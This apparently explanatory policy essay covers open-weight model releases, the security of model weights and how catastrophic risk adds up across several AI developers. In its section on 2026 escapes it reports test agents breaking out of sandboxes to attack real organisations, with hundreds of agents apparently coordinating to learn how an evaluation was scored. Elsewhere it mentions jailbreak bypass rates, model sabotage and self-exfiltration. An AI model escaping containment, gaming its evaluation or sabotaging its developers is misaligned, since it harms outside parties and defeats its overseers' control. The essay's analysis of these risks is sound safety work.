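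The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

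Anthropic was harsher in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that Z.AI had significantly increased what malicious actors can do, though they granted that defenders benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.AI in selling hosted models, so it has a reason to stress this point, but Irregular's finding on refusals agrees with it. The bypass rate also matters less than it seems, because stronger refusals would have protected only Z.AI's own service.

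The two weeks gave defenders a head start, since Z.AI's partners could begin repairs before attackers had the weights. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Two weeks is a short time for those repairs. Anthropic had a similarly capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, five months before its post on GLM-5.3. It limited access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

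Staging also puts the reversible steps first, so that outsiders can report problems while the developer can still withhold the weights. This only works as a safeguard if the developer is willing to stop. If it has already promised the weights by a certain date, testers have little time to find a problem, and announcing a delay would be awkward for the developer if they found one.

### What the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework recommends

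In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published the framework for open-weight models discussed earlier. They present the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice, so Z.AI was assessing its own release. The framework is still the most detailed attempt by an open-weight developer to say when it should not release a model.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should be treated as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Filters reduce the risk from a hosted model, while an open-weight model is exposed to every kind of attacker at once and to whatever they do to it.

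The invented figures for a hosted filter show how large the difference could be. Suppose a hosted model would add 4 successes per 1,000 attempts without its filter, and a developer accepts it because the filter blocks 90% of attackers, leaving 0.4 per 1,000. An open-weight model with no lasting filter would match that only if its full uplift were a tenth as large. Tse and colleagues do not quantify the gap, and other free models would narrow it, but on these assumptions a slightly lower threshold would not be nearly enough.

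They sort models into three zones:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even if people strip the safeguards or train the model for harm. The developer may publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring of their effects.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and by the sites that host the model. The developer chooses a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or a hosted service while it evaluates publishing the weights.
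- Red: the model has crossed a line set for a specific danger, such as biological threats. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

Open-weight models differ most from hosted ones in the yellow zone, because developers manage hosted models there with identity checks and filters, which they cannot enforce once people download the weights. If an open-weight model turns out to be in the red zone after its release, only the rest of society can respond, for example by patching software or screening DNA orders.

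Tse and colleagues also advise basing the scrutiny of a release on how its capabilities compare with those of the best closed models. For a release that exceeds them, they recommend the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One at the same level would get standard tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry. This makes sense because thousands of small models appear every year, and auditing each would burden universities and start-ups for almost no gain in safety.

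But the same document warns that small increases in risk can compound across releases into a large one, even when each looks acceptable on its own. If each release may raise the risk from downloadable models by up to 10%, eight releases could more than double it. Measuring distance from the closed frontier misses this because, as closed models improve, open-weight models can become more dangerous every year while staying "well below" the frontier and qualifying for the lightest checks.

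The closed frontier is also the wrong baseline for measuring what attackers gain from an open release, because the best closed models have filters and sometimes require approval to use. GLM-5.3 trailed them by around four months but was still the strongest hacking model that anyone could download. Tse and colleagues do not say how far behind counts as "well below". If a four-month lag qualifies, GLM-5.3 would have needed less scrutiny than Z.AI gave it.

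Part of the conflict goes away if developers use the distance rule only to decide how thoroughly to test a model, and use the zones, which are based on absolute risk, to decide whether to release it. However, a simplified evaluation may miss that a model belongs in the red zone. A developer could fix this by basing its scrutiny on the distance from the closed frontier or the distance from the threshold, whichever is more worrying. Tse and colleagues suggest something close to this when they ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have shifted the right threshold for release.

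They allow thresholds to rise when society becomes more resilient. A society that repairs its software quickly or screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences can safely handle more capable models. A competitor's release does not itself make anyone more resilient, although it may prompt people to prepare.

### What openness gives in return

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked leading American models to help investigate, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Axios reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Filters struggle to tell defenders from attackers, so a defender who has only hosted models may be unable to use them when responding to an attack.

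The case for releasing weights goes beyond security. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, which hosted services rarely allow, and check the developer's claims themselves. Hospitals and government offices can run a model on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. People can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and poorer countries gain a way to take part in developing AI. Open-weight models also make it harder for a few companies to control access and prices. Tse and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's judgement that such benefits may outweigh the added risk of releasing weights.

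Developers tend to count these benefits in full but count only the risks that a release adds to those of existing models. If a comparable model is already free to download, hospitals can use that one, so much of the benefit is already available, just as the danger is. A fair comparison would count only what the new release adds to each. Some benefits remain even when capabilities match, such as a second supplier, a more permissive licence, or the chance to inspect this particular developer's work. A model that is much cheaper to run adds to both the good and the harm, because it lowers costs for clinics and attackers alike.

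Openness also leads to fraud and attacks. According to Axios, researchers at the company Dream reported in the week of Z.AI's announcement that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. One incident can't settle whether the benefits outweigh the harms, but it shows that misuse of open models isn't just hypothetical.

### Government policy on open weights

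The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, addressed this question in a July 2024 report. The agency looked at what open weights add compared with closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future, and it advised the government to keep monitoring the risks and be ready to act.

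The Trump administration moved further towards openness. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, under which CAISI tests Chinese models, encouraged American open-weight models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, including gpt-oss. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by more than 1,000% since January 2025, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". On this view, which applies the substitution argument to countries, an American company that withholds its weights sends users to a Chinese model.

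Attitudes may have shifted by August 2026, when Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models now that they were starting to rival closed ones. Any American rule would have limited reach, because several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies and people around the world have already downloaded them.

Other governments rely on duties for developers. According to Tse and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice asks providers of the riskiest openly licensed models to evaluate them, try to break them, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Anyone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its capabilities or risks also becomes a provider. In China, a national standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and state which uses are prohibited.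 These measures put pressure on identifiable companies and hosting sites, but an anonymous person who removes a model's safeguards and shares the result is much harder to reach.

### A checklist for judging a release

A developer that says its open-weight model only matches what is already public should be able to answer the following questions, and outsiders can ask them too.

1. Which models make up the baseline, and can people download them today? A rival's hosted model does not count as a free substitute, and neither does one whose weights are merely promised.
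2. How does the model compare with a baseline from a fixed earlier date? This is the question that catches a series of small steps.
3. Did testers alter the model as an attacker would, and did they do the same to the older one? Altering only the new model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is the safer mistake.
4. Do the tests cover the step at which attackers get stuck? For GLM-5.3, finding flaws and exploiting them gave opposite answers.
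5. Is the new model cheaper for the same result? Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled leading closed models at roughly half the running cost. List prices can mislead, though. In CAISI's 2025 tests GPT-5-mini did as well as DeepSeek V3.1 or better and cost about 35% less on average, once the testers counted retries and other overheads. The useful figure is the cost of one success.
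6. Does it run on smaller machines? GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 217 GB as the minimum for running it, which rules out an ordinary laptop. A model that could do the same on a laptop would reach many more people, and leave no hosting company in a position to notice them.
7. Is it easier to adapt? Good documentation and well-supported tools help attackers as well as honest users. Other people had already posted 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 and 3 retrained ones when Hugging Face was counting about 410,000 downloads a month. A restrictive licence does little here, since somebody planning an attack will ignore it.
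8. What result would have stopped the release, and did the developer write it down before testing began?

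## Deciding how strongly to protect weights when similar ones are public

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to protect them from theft. The usual reference on this is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the non-profit research organisation RAND (2024). It points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has published it. This is less clearly true of a private model that only resembles a public one, because a thief would get something they couldn't have downloaded. How much that is worth depends on who the thief is and what the model can do.

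### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI organisations. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, armed break-ins and tricking staff into giving up their passwords. They also sorted attackers into five groups by their resources. Each security level (SL) describes the protection a system needs against one of those groups.

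| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers and off staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
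| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Outside live use, weights sit on a completely isolated network |

Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a capable attacker will probably know of some flaws that the defenders don't.

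The hardware limit at SL4 relies on the size of a leading model's weights, which take up terabytes. If the hardware lets data out at only one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte takes more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work and whether they would get in the way of legitimate use.

Experts agree much less about the upper security levels than the lower ones. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

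### The levels in company policies

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies and lists weight protection as a common element. The level of protection a threshold calls for varies. The table compares the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* with Anthropic's July 2026 policy.

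| Dangerous capability | Google DeepMind recommends | Anthropic recommends for the whole industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with modest resources or basic training make weapons | SL2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft | At least its present protections |
| Helping a well-funded team make novel chemical or biological weapons | No separate level | Roughly SL4 | At least its present protections, covering more uses |
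| Helping with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | No threshold | No threshold |
| Substantially speeding up AI research | SL3 | Roughly SL4 if the pace doubles | Ambitious research on security, with no level promised |
| Automating AI research | SL4 | Roughly SL4 | The same |

SL2+ is Google DeepMind's addition to RAND's scale. It adds measures such as background checks and a security team on call around the clock to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Earlier versions of the company's framework recommended plain SL2, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic's current protections, called ASL-3, include filters as well as security and are not the same as RAND's SL3.

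The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how much assurance its safeguards must provide, so its promise of security controls at High isn't much of a commitment.

Google DeepMind chose SL2+ for models that could help with weapons by considering who could both steal the model and use it. People with low to medium resources would gain the most from this help, but they are unlikely to be capable of the kind of theft SL3 is meant to stop.

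### Why a developer might relax

A thief gains nothing by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. Either would save the thief the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. Protecting the weights also slows the developer's research. RAND warns that Security Level 4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the lower levels. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, but others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

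Expensive security can also distort how a company judges its own models. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. A developer that avoids declaring a crossing for this reason leaves the weights exposed and gives the public a misleading picture of the risk.

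A rival may not need to steal a stronger model's weights, because it can train its own model on that model's answers, which is called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of other people's conversations with American models, which is hard for the American companies to stop. Distillation weakens the case for strong weight security. But the Chinese models whose progress observers attribute to it have not quite matched the best American ones, and nobody can distil an unreleased model without first getting its answers.

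### What a thief still gains

Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best hosted ones, so a developer at the frontier usually has capabilities the public doesn't. That lead may not cover every skill, though. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 trails the top American models overall but did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Someone who wanted only that skill would have no reason to steal either of those two models.

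Someone who breaks into a developer's servers could also steal more than its released model. The servers may hold unreleased models, partly trained versions, and testers' copies trained to almost never refuse. Comparing the released model with the best public one leaves these out.

Besides weights, developers hold the methods for making their next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), extends RAND's five security levels for weights to techniques and design know-how. These are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. A few lines of code or a short conversation can reveal one.

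Securing weights won't by itself protect such methods, but many of the same measures help protect both. RAND's lists of measures for weights and for insights both include insider-risk programmes and supplier checks at the third security level. A developer that drops these measures because free models match its own would also expose techniques that can't be learned from any free model.

### A four-month lead and an eighteen-month programme

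The comparison with public models also becomes misleading over time. Suppose a developer finishes a stronger model every six months, a free equivalent appears four months after each one, and a serious security programme takes 18 months to build. The table shows how many months of each model's lead the programme would protect.

| Model finished in month | Free equivalent in month | Protected if the programme starts in month 0 | Protected if it starts when this model is finished |
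|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 months | 0 months |
| 6 | 10 | 0 months | 0 months |
| 12 | 16 | 0 months | 0 months |
| 18 | 22 | 4 months | 0 months |
| 24 | 28 | 4 months | 0 months |

In month 0 the developer can truthfully say that the programme won't protect its current model's lead, because the free equivalent will arrive 14 months before the programme is finished. It can say the same in months 6, 12 and 18. If it treats this as a reason not to start each time, it will never have strong security for any model, including one that can automate AI research. The developer should instead base the decision on what it expects its models to be able to do when the programme is finished, and how far ahead of the public ones they will be.

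The 18-month figure is an assumption, and the top level would probably take longer. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a national programme to make SL5 possible, with the White House coordinating the work across government over two to three years. RAND advises organisations that need to climb several levels quickly to start the slowest measures early, alongside the easier ones. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken and said that SL5 isn't currently possible.

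A developer might answer that protecting a four-month lead doesn't justify years of slower research. That is probably right for some capabilities. The slowdown may also shrink. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of a standard for AI data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and argue that such standards should be designed with productivity in mind.

The developer can also treat measures that protect one model differently from those that protect everything. Once a free equivalent of an older model is available, the developer can reasonably let more staff handle the older model's weights, or let customers run it on their own machines. But it should base secure hardware, staff vetting and network design on what the next model needs, because a dismantled security programme, unlike a relaxed filter, could take as long to restore as it took to build.

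### Novices

Public weights weaken the case for security most at the threshold for helping novices make known weapons. These novices can't steal weights from a well-defended company, so theft helps them only if a more skilled thief publishes or sells the weights.

In the invented figures from the start, 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed with the developer's unfiltered model, compared with 9 with the best free model and 1 with neither. Suppose people make those 1,000 attempts at a steady rate over a year, and a thief publishes the weights on the day the model is finished. If a free model catches up after four months, about 333 attempts happen before then, and the leak adds about a third of a success. With no free model, it would add 9 successes a year. If the best free model gave only 5 successes per 1,000 attempts, the leak would add about 1.7 before free models caught up.

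Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about novices without relying on what rivals had done. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop. Previously it had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for states. It reasoned that the weapons threat depends on many people getting unguarded access, which is more likely through a jailbreak that works on every question than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For its AI research threshold, it was concerned about sabotage by the model inside the company, which generally doesn't involve theft.

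That reasoning would hold even if no other company had a comparable model. Its weak point is that a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone unguarded access, so whether any of those few employees would do it matters more than how many there are. Google DeepMind moved the other way in April 2026 by adding protection against insiders to the security level it recommends for weapons help.

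### States

States can steal weights that novices can't, but they gain less from a model that helps beginners because they already employ specialists. Neither a public model nor a stolen one would help them much with known weapons. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns well-funded teams that lack a handful of world-leading experts. For such teams, a public model would make theft pointless only if it could also replace those experts, and tests of how well it helps novices wouldn't show whether it could.

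In hacking, a lead of a few months matters more. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model with strong hacking skills. It still recommends only SL2+, arguing that defenders can adapt with automated tools and that higher security would slow innovation too much. But defenders need time to adapt, and protecting the weights gives them that time. If a state had stolen Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic limited it to trusted defenders, it could have looked for the same flaws as the defenders before anyone fixed them. A free model with similar skill five months later would not have given it the same chance.

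### Automated AI research

A thief can use a stolen model for AI research and build a better one. Suppose the best public model makes a research team work 1.5 times as fast and a stolen one makes it work twice as fast. In the four months before a free equivalent appears, a team with the stolen model does eight months' worth of work instead of six. The thief keeps those two extra months of progress after the free model arrives, whereas a stolen model's advantage in helping with weapons disappears.

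Two months isn't catastrophic in itself, but the improved model could speed up the next round of research, which could speed up the one after that, while everyone else works with the older model. Google DeepMind warns that anyone with enough computing power and a model that fully automates AI research could quickly reach capabilities far beyond the company's other thresholds, so it recommends SL4 for such a model. It recommends only SL3 for a model that speeds up research without fully automating it, partly because it expects the gains to come from whole systems of models and workflows, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief.

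Security at this threshold also guards against a model copying itself out of the company. Google DeepMind counts this among the benefits, although RAND didn't design its security levels for that purpose. The availability of similar public models doesn't reduce this risk.

### Security that depends on other developers

Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release doesn't move them. But the company says it may adjust the recommended security level if its model isn't meaningfully different from publicly available models with weaker security. It also counts security as adequate if it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. OpenAI's competitor clause at least requires safeguards to remain more protective than the rival's, while Google DeepMind would accept equal protection.

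"Publicly available" could mean models that anyone can download or hosted models that anyone can use. The weights of a rival's poorly protected hosted model could be stolen, but the rival can still improve its security. Treating those weights as already public would give up the chance to protect them.

As it did in 2025, Google DeepMind argues that its recommendations will have "limited social utility" unless the entire field adopts them. This is partly true. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and a state tries to steal all three, with a 50% chance of success against weak security and 5% against strong security. If all three developers have weak security, the state gets at least one model about 88% of the time. That falls to 76% if one developer strengthens its security, 55% if two do, and 14% if all three do. So the first developer to act lowers the risk, but by much less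 than the last. If one developer's model is ahead of the others, its security matters more, because the state can't get an equally capable model elsewhere.

Anthropic's old policy committed it to a standard equivalent to SL4 at higher capability levels, although it could lower its safeguards if rivals didn't match them. Since February 2026, SL4 has been only a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic now starts from a lower level and will go higher only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. They also note that it hasn't weakened any protection already in place. The change matters most when nobody can tell how well rivals protect their weights, because the old policy would then have kept security high, while the new one leaves it where it is.

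Both companies therefore make SL4 depend on collective adoption at the AI research threshold, where a small lead may be most valuable to a thief. Google DeepMind says the whole field must adopt it, and Anthropic plans ambitious security research at that threshold but doesn't commit to SL4.

Anthropic also describes how cooperation could reduce the security each developer needs. It thinks security should be strong enough to withstand the most capable plausible attacker not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime wouldn't need to protect their weights from one another, presumably because a member that obtained another's model would still have to apply the same safeguards to it. Each member has less to fear from the others when they protect their models well, whereas Google DeepMind's provision lets a company relax its security when others protect their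 models badly. SL4 is mainly meant to stop state hackers, however, so an agreement among companies would lower the required level only if it also bound the governments that employ those hackers.

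## Adding up the risk when several developers cross the same line

When several developers have equally capable models, a state needs to steal only one. Risks that start inside a developer's own systems, such as an agent breaking out of a test, add up differently.

### Replaceable risk and separately added risk

When one unguarded model can already help people make weapons, a second adds little risk because mostly the same people would use either one, as in the weapons filter example.

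Harm that starts in a developer's own systems adds to the risk from other developers, just as a second careless virus laboratory adds to the risk of a leak. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

| Danger | Does a rival's equal model already cause this harm? | What makes the total grow |
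|---|---|---|
| Someone gets help with a weapon | Largely, if the rival's model is free and people switch to it | Mostly the first unguarded model |
| A chatbot gives harmful health advice | No | The number of people using such chatbots |
| An agent escapes from a test and attacks outsiders | No | Each developer that runs such agents |
| A misaligned model sabotages its developer's work | No | Each developer that relies on such a model |
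| A thief takes the weights | Partly, because the thief may gain little that is new | Each poorly protected copy |

The second row has an exception. If strict safeguards annoy users and they leave for a less careful competitor, some of the accidents happen there instead. A developer could fairly count those accidents, but it would need evidence that users leave because of the safeguards.

Sabotage has no such exception. Anthropic has a threshold for models that a company relies on heavily, that can access sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to act on their own and to deceive. It worries that such a model could make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by manipulating how its successors are trained or the evidence about their safety. If a competitor's model is doing the same thing at its own company, both companies have the problem.

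Most models carry both kinds of risk, so a developer that wants to use a competitor clause has to separate them first. The policies don't require this.

### Escapes during testing in 2026

The clearest evidence that separately added risks recur comes from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

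After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three models had breached three organisations since April because the tests were misconfigured, and that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Agents that AISI was testing also acted against real people and organisations in 2026.

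Two competing companies and a government institute had the same sort of failure within a few months. Each had given capable agents hacking tasks, and the agents reached targets outside the test. OpenAI's failure did not make Anthropic's less likely or less harmful to the three organisations affected. The public accounts show that containment fails repeatedly, but they describe nothing close to mass casualties, so they are much weaker evidence of how often a failure would turn into a disaster. The count is probably too low, since Anthropic published its findings only after OpenAI did, and other developers may not have looked for such failures.

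OpenAI has since concluded that it can't rely only on sandboxes, the walled-off environments in which it tests models. It says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, isolates them further from the underlying computers, monitors internal uses that involve tools, and has its strongest models try to break out. These measures reduce OpenAI's own contribution to the risk regardless of what Anthropic or any other developer does.

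### Five developers at 1% each

Suppose that five developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster through their own systems. The chance that all five get through the year safely is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 4.9% a year, and about 39% over ten years.

To hold the total risk to 1% a year, each of the five developers would have to cut its own annual risk by a factor of five, to about 0.2%. This is the value of p that solves 1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.01.

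Each of the five can nevertheless make several reassuring statements, and all of them are true:

- It has a 99% chance of getting through the year without a disaster.
- It raises the total by less than one percentage point, from 3.9% to 4.9%.
- If it closed tomorrow, the total would still be almost four times the limit.

These statements compare one developer's risk with a total that the others have already made large, but the limit applies to the total. The last statement sounds better when the other four developers are more reckless.

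A developer that cuts its accident risk lowers the total by about the same amount whether or not the others do the same. If the five developers cut their risk from 1% to 0.2% one after another, the total falls from 4.9% to 4.1%, 3.4%, 2.6%, 1.8% and finally 1.0%, or about 0.8 points each time. In the example of a state trying to steal one of three equal models, the last developer to improve its security did more than three times as much good as the first. Google DeepMind's argument that some protections have little social value unless everyone adopts them therefore fits theft much better than accidents.

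*marginal risk is bs* makes a simpler argument, based on each developer's share of the total risk. There are only three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, so a typical developer accounts for between a third and a tenth of the total. If the total is unacceptable because it includes human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

A commenter on that post showed that the division fails when risks are very large. In the commenter's example, three developers are each 80% likely to build a system able to kill everyone, and any such system is 90% likely to be unsafe. The first one built decides the outcome. The chance of extinction is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third adds only 2.9 points because extinction was already likely without it. The author accepted the correction and replied that simple division works better for smaller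 risks.

The developers' risks are also probably not independent, since they use similar technology. If a single hidden flaw would cause a disaster at all five or at none, the total would be 1%, and no single developer could lower it by withdrawing. If half of each developer's 1% came from such a shared flaw, the total would be about 3%. Williams and colleagues worry about the opposite effect, in which several escaped systems make one another more dangerous, perhaps by exchanging code. The METR findings make this more plausible, although the agents there all belonged to one company. Each developer's 1% figure would have to include these interactions before anyone could add it to the others.

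The total risk depends on how many risky decisions each developer makes, as well as on how many developers there are. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, expects companies to keep "rolling the dice" on whether their latest system is the dangerous one. He compares this to Trinity, the first nuclear test, before which physicists had to rule out the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. He thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of that would probably have been too high. If five developers each made four decisions a year, each decision carrying a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the total chance would be about 2% a year.

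### Why careful companies still take too much risk

None of this requires anyone to be dishonest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two firms racing to deploy an advanced system. Let I be the cost of the investment, π the chance that deployment goes safely, and D the loss to each firm if it doesn't. When the winner takes everything, a firm that fully counts its own possible ruin should deploy once the prize is worth at least

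(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

A planner looking after both firms would count the loss twice, because a disaster ruins the loser of the race too:

(I + 2 × (1 − π) × D) / π

With invented values of 10 for I, 100 for D and 90% for π, the firm deploys once the prize reaches about 22, while the planner waits until it reaches about 33. For any prize in between, a careful firm deploys even though the two firms together would be better off waiting. If five firms would be ruined instead of two, the planner's minimum prize rises to about 67. Counting losses to the public, which the model leaves out, would raise it further.

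### Small contributions in moral philosophy

Philosophers have argued for decades about people who each contribute a little to a large harm. Much of the debate goes back to "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The chapter supports parts of both sides of the argument about rivals.

One mistake is to credit or blame each person for an equal share of what a group does. Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners, a fifth is ready to replace any of them, and one of the four could save ten other people alone somewhere else. That person should go, because the fifth would step in and ten more lives would be saved, even though dividing a hundred by four credits each rescuer with 25. A developer reasons in the same way when it moves effort from a filter everyone can get around to a danger only it can reduce.

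Another mistake is to ignore small chances. Parfit thought we may usually ignore them, but not when an act could affect very many people or when people will take the same chance very many times. Both conditions hold here. If a disaster would kill a million people, the fifth developer's 0.96 percentage points amount to about 9,600 expected deaths a year.

A further mistake is to look only at the effects of single acts. If two gunmen fire at the same moment and either bullet would have killed the victim, neither made things worse, given what the other did. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Williams and colleagues give a legal parallel in which a worker spends time in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Every mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in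 some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

Shelly Kagan, in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), tried to solve such cases without appealing to sets. If a butcher orders 25 more chickens after every 25 sold, most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken ordered. A developer already makes this kind of calculation about misuse when it estimates how many blocked people would switch to another model. If the expected difference is zero, Kagan's argument gives the developer no reason to keep the filter.

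Julia Nefsky replied that this doesn't cover every case, because some harms may have no single act that triggers them, and a person may know that their own act is nowhere near a trigger. In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), she argued that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. An act can do this when the outcome might otherwise fail to come about partly because too few people act that way.

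The disagreement matters only for replaceable risk, because Parfit, Kagan and Nefsky would all give a developer a reason to reduce a 1% chance of causing a disaster. For replaceable risk, Nefsky's condition separates two situations. If three hosted models have the same weapons skill and no free equivalent exists, the effort to keep that skill from novices could fail because one company dropped its filter, so each filter can help. Once an equally good open-weight model is out and would-be attackers know about it, that effort fails however many hosted models have filters. A filter may still stop people who wouldn't switch to the open model, but Kagan would count that difference too.

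### A limit on the total

A capability threshold applies to one developer's model, but a risk threshold sets how much harm is acceptable, so it can cover all developers together. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. It recommends eventually expressing this tolerance as probability times severity, as nuclear regulation does. In early 2025 no developer had stated its tolerance in that way, so each was setting one implicitly through its choice of safeguards.

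The same framework calls for each developer to set and document a risk tolerance, which is awkward if the tolerance belongs to society as a whole. If five developers each used society's whole tolerance as their own limit, their combined risk could be five times what society accepts.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows how a common limit might be calculated. It builds on a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who proposed measuring misuse by its expected harm and using risk models to set capability thresholds. For each way of causing harm, the calculation multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would happen without AI. A further multiplier depends on how the model is released. It is 1 for a service open to the public and lower for vetted customers, and it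 can exceed 1 for open weights.

This would make companies' promises comparable, which they often aren't. OpenAI's High threshold for hacking depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could cross the first without yet crossing the second, so two developers may disagree about whether they have crossed the same line.

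Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor, meaning a minimum that applies to every company and that any company may exceed. Such a floor still doesn't limit the combined risk from all companies. Suppose it requires action once a model adds $1 billion a year in expected hacking damage, and five developers each stop at $900 million. Together they could add as much as $4.5 billion a year without any of them reaching the floor. Nobody would notice the increase in the statistics either, since one estimate puts global cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

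The five figures may also overlap, since the same criminals could use any of the models. For misuse, somebody has to estimate the harm from all the models together. For accidents, escapes and sabotage, adding the developers' figures is a reasonable start.

How much total risk to accept is as much a political question as a technical one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A single developer with a 1% annual risk of catastrophe would reach 4.9% over five years, well below that level, while five such developers together would reach 22%. These frameworks would demand action at 10%, but that doesn't make 9% acceptable. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither companies nor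 governments should set the thresholds alone.

### Dividing the total among developers

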